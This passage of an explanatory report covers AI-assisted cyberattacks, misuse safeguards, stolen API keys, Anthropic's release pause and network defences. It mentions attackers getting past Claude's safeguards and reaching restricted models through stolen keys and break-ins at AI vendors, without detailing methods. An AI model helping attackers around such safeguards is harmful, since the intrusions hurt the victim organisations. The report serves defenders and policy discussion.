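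But restricting access also leaves defenders out. Tan said that Singapore's government did not have Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. The American order in June barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, regardless of their reasons for wanting them.

It is also hard to check whether someone is a legitimate professional. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. The former security intern in the Changsha espionage group was interviewing at another security company. Both might have looked respectable to a company that checked only their professional record. Other criminals have tried to reach restricted models by breaking into AI vendors and evaluators with access to them.

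Finally, an AI company can warn victims and publish indicators of compromise. Anthropic was more open about indicators in September 2026 than when it disclosed the Chinese-linked campaign. It published them for several groups, including the ShinyHunters affiliates, and worked with victims and authorities to limit the damage. But some indicators go out of date quickly. The Russian espionage group's agents kept rebuilding its malware, so a published description of one version might not match the next.

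### Stolen keys, open models and lawful users

All these measures are weaker if the attacker uses someone else's account. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. In another case, an attacker used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers, not from its own systems.

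If a thief found Harrow's key in the code of its booking website and used it to attack another haulage company, cancelling the key would stop the thief, but it would also stop whatever Harrow was using the key for. Anthropic therefore advises customers to protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their main systems.

Open-weight models are a more basic problem because anyone can download them and run them privately. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, gave this as the reason AI companies' safeguards were not enough, according to The Straits Times' *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*. Most criminals still prefer commercial models, so safeguards on those models affect a large share of attackers, but that share may shrink as open models improve.

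Stricter filters would also block more lawful work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a model to test a server for weaknesses, and that 990 have the owner's permission while 10 are attackers. A filter that stops 90 percent of the attackers and only 5 percent of the legitimate users would block 9 attackers and about 50 legitimate users. The same problem arises whenever lawful users greatly outnumber attackers. A large security firm can apply for verified access, but Harrow's only technician may give up if a filter blocks a check of the booking website.

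### Anthropic's release pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it he announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause covers "some" of those models and will last until systems for detecting and preventing misuse improve.

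The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. This delay is separate from the release pause and is meant to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. The release pause is more relevant to attackers, since it keeps a new model from the public until Anthropic thinks its filters are good enough, though many headlines were about the training delay.

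Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the training delay and that the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. The first objection applies less to the release pause, because outsiders can at least see whether a new model goes on sale. The second applies fully, because Anthropic has not published a test its filters must pass, such as the share of attacks they should stop. Amodei seems to accept part of this criticism. He has asked for laws that would let regulators halt the release of unsafe models, arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough.

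The pause may keep attackers from getting better models, but it also leaves the ones they already use on the market. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

Even thezvi, a critic of Amodei's essay, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. That may be true of ordinary misuse, but it is harder to accept for persistent attackers, who got past Claude's safeguards in both cases behind the Check Point story.

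### Why victims seldom saw the AI

Check Point Research observed that in most of its cases, the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring, not the victim's defenses, revealed AI's role. The evidence mostly supports this. Anthropic's monitoring exposed the Chinese-linked campaign, and the attackers' carelessness exposed most of the others.

A victim may not notice the intrusion at all, or may notice it without realising that an AI agent is behind it. The first failure is much worse. If Harrow sees an intruder copying its payroll, it should cut the connection whether the intruder is a person or a program. Knowing that the intruder is an agent still helps, because Harrow should then expect it to try many machines at once and leave little time to decide how to respond.

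Some defenders can tell an AI agent from a human attacker. In The Business Times' *‘Not how humans act’*, Reuben Koh says that agents are recognisable because "no human would do it that way". Sysdig recognised an agent from its commands, and Hugging Face recognised one from Hugging Face's own logs. These are all technology companies or specialists, and a haulage company or a city health department would probably not have kept the records needed to do the same.

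The gap may also be smaller than it looks, since a company that spots an agent and shuts it out has little reason to publicise the attack. But it could grow if attackers move to models on their own computers, because monitoring by AI providers would then reveal less and investigators would depend even more on attackers being careless.

### Which ordinary defences would have mattered

Most of the documented attackers used weaknesses that defenders had known about for years.

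| Case | Weakness the attacker used | Defence that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican agencies | Missing fixes, unsupported systems, readable passwords | Updates, replacing old systems, protecting stored passwords |
| FortiGate firewalls | Public administration pages with weak passwords | A second login step, or no public access |
| Database theft of 10 May | A missing fix, then stored cloud passwords | The fix, and accounts with fewer rights |
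| ShinyHunters affiliates | Mostly stolen passwords and keys | Keys that expire quickly and open little |
| PaperCut campaign | New flaws, already under attack when emergency fixes appeared | Less exposure to the internet, separated networks, fast response |

Faster patching alone would not have affected several of these attacks. CISA acknowledges this limit in its directive, which focuses on the edge of the network. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) reports CISA's explanation that attackers inside a network mostly rely on valid passwords and weak settings. CISA recommends safer settings, dividing the network into separate parts, and login methods that a fake website cannot capture.

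Dividing the network is especially useful against a fast attacker. If Harrow's web server has no connection to the payroll system and holds no password for it, an agent that takes over the server in two minutes still can't move from there to payroll. Trend Micro saw attackers blocked in this way at well-defended organisations during the Mexican campaign. Backups need the same separation, since the French-speaking activist tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

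Anthropic has not published how the attackers in the Chinese-linked campaign entered each victim's network, so outsiders cannot say which defence would have worked.

### What defensive AI adds

The Five Eyes agencies advised defenders to use AI to find flaws earlier, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster. The Business Times went further and called AI "the only viable defence" in its subheading. The Monterrey water utility is a counterexample, because careful maintenance limited how far the attacker got.

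AI helps defenders most when they have too much to read. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct the intrusion into its systems afterwards, and a model could do the same during an attack. That would help against agents like those in the PaperCut campaign, which could take over a network before anyone read the alerts.

But to be quick enough, the defender's AI may have to act without waiting for a person's approval. If it detects Harrow's web server trying to log in to 20 other machines at three in the morning, it can disconnect the server at once. Sometimes the cause will be a technician's backup program, and Harrow will have taken its own booking website offline unnecessarily. That would do a haulage company little harm, but a hospital or a water utility would need to decide in advance which machines the AI may disconnect without approval.

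Using AI to find flaws also creates work, because somebody has to write a fix for each one and thousands of organisations have to install it. CISA's officials blamed AI-assisted discovery, by researchers as well as attackers, for part of the growing load on defenders who were "already struggling to keep up". A large software company may be able to handle the extra work, but Harrow still has only one technician to do it.
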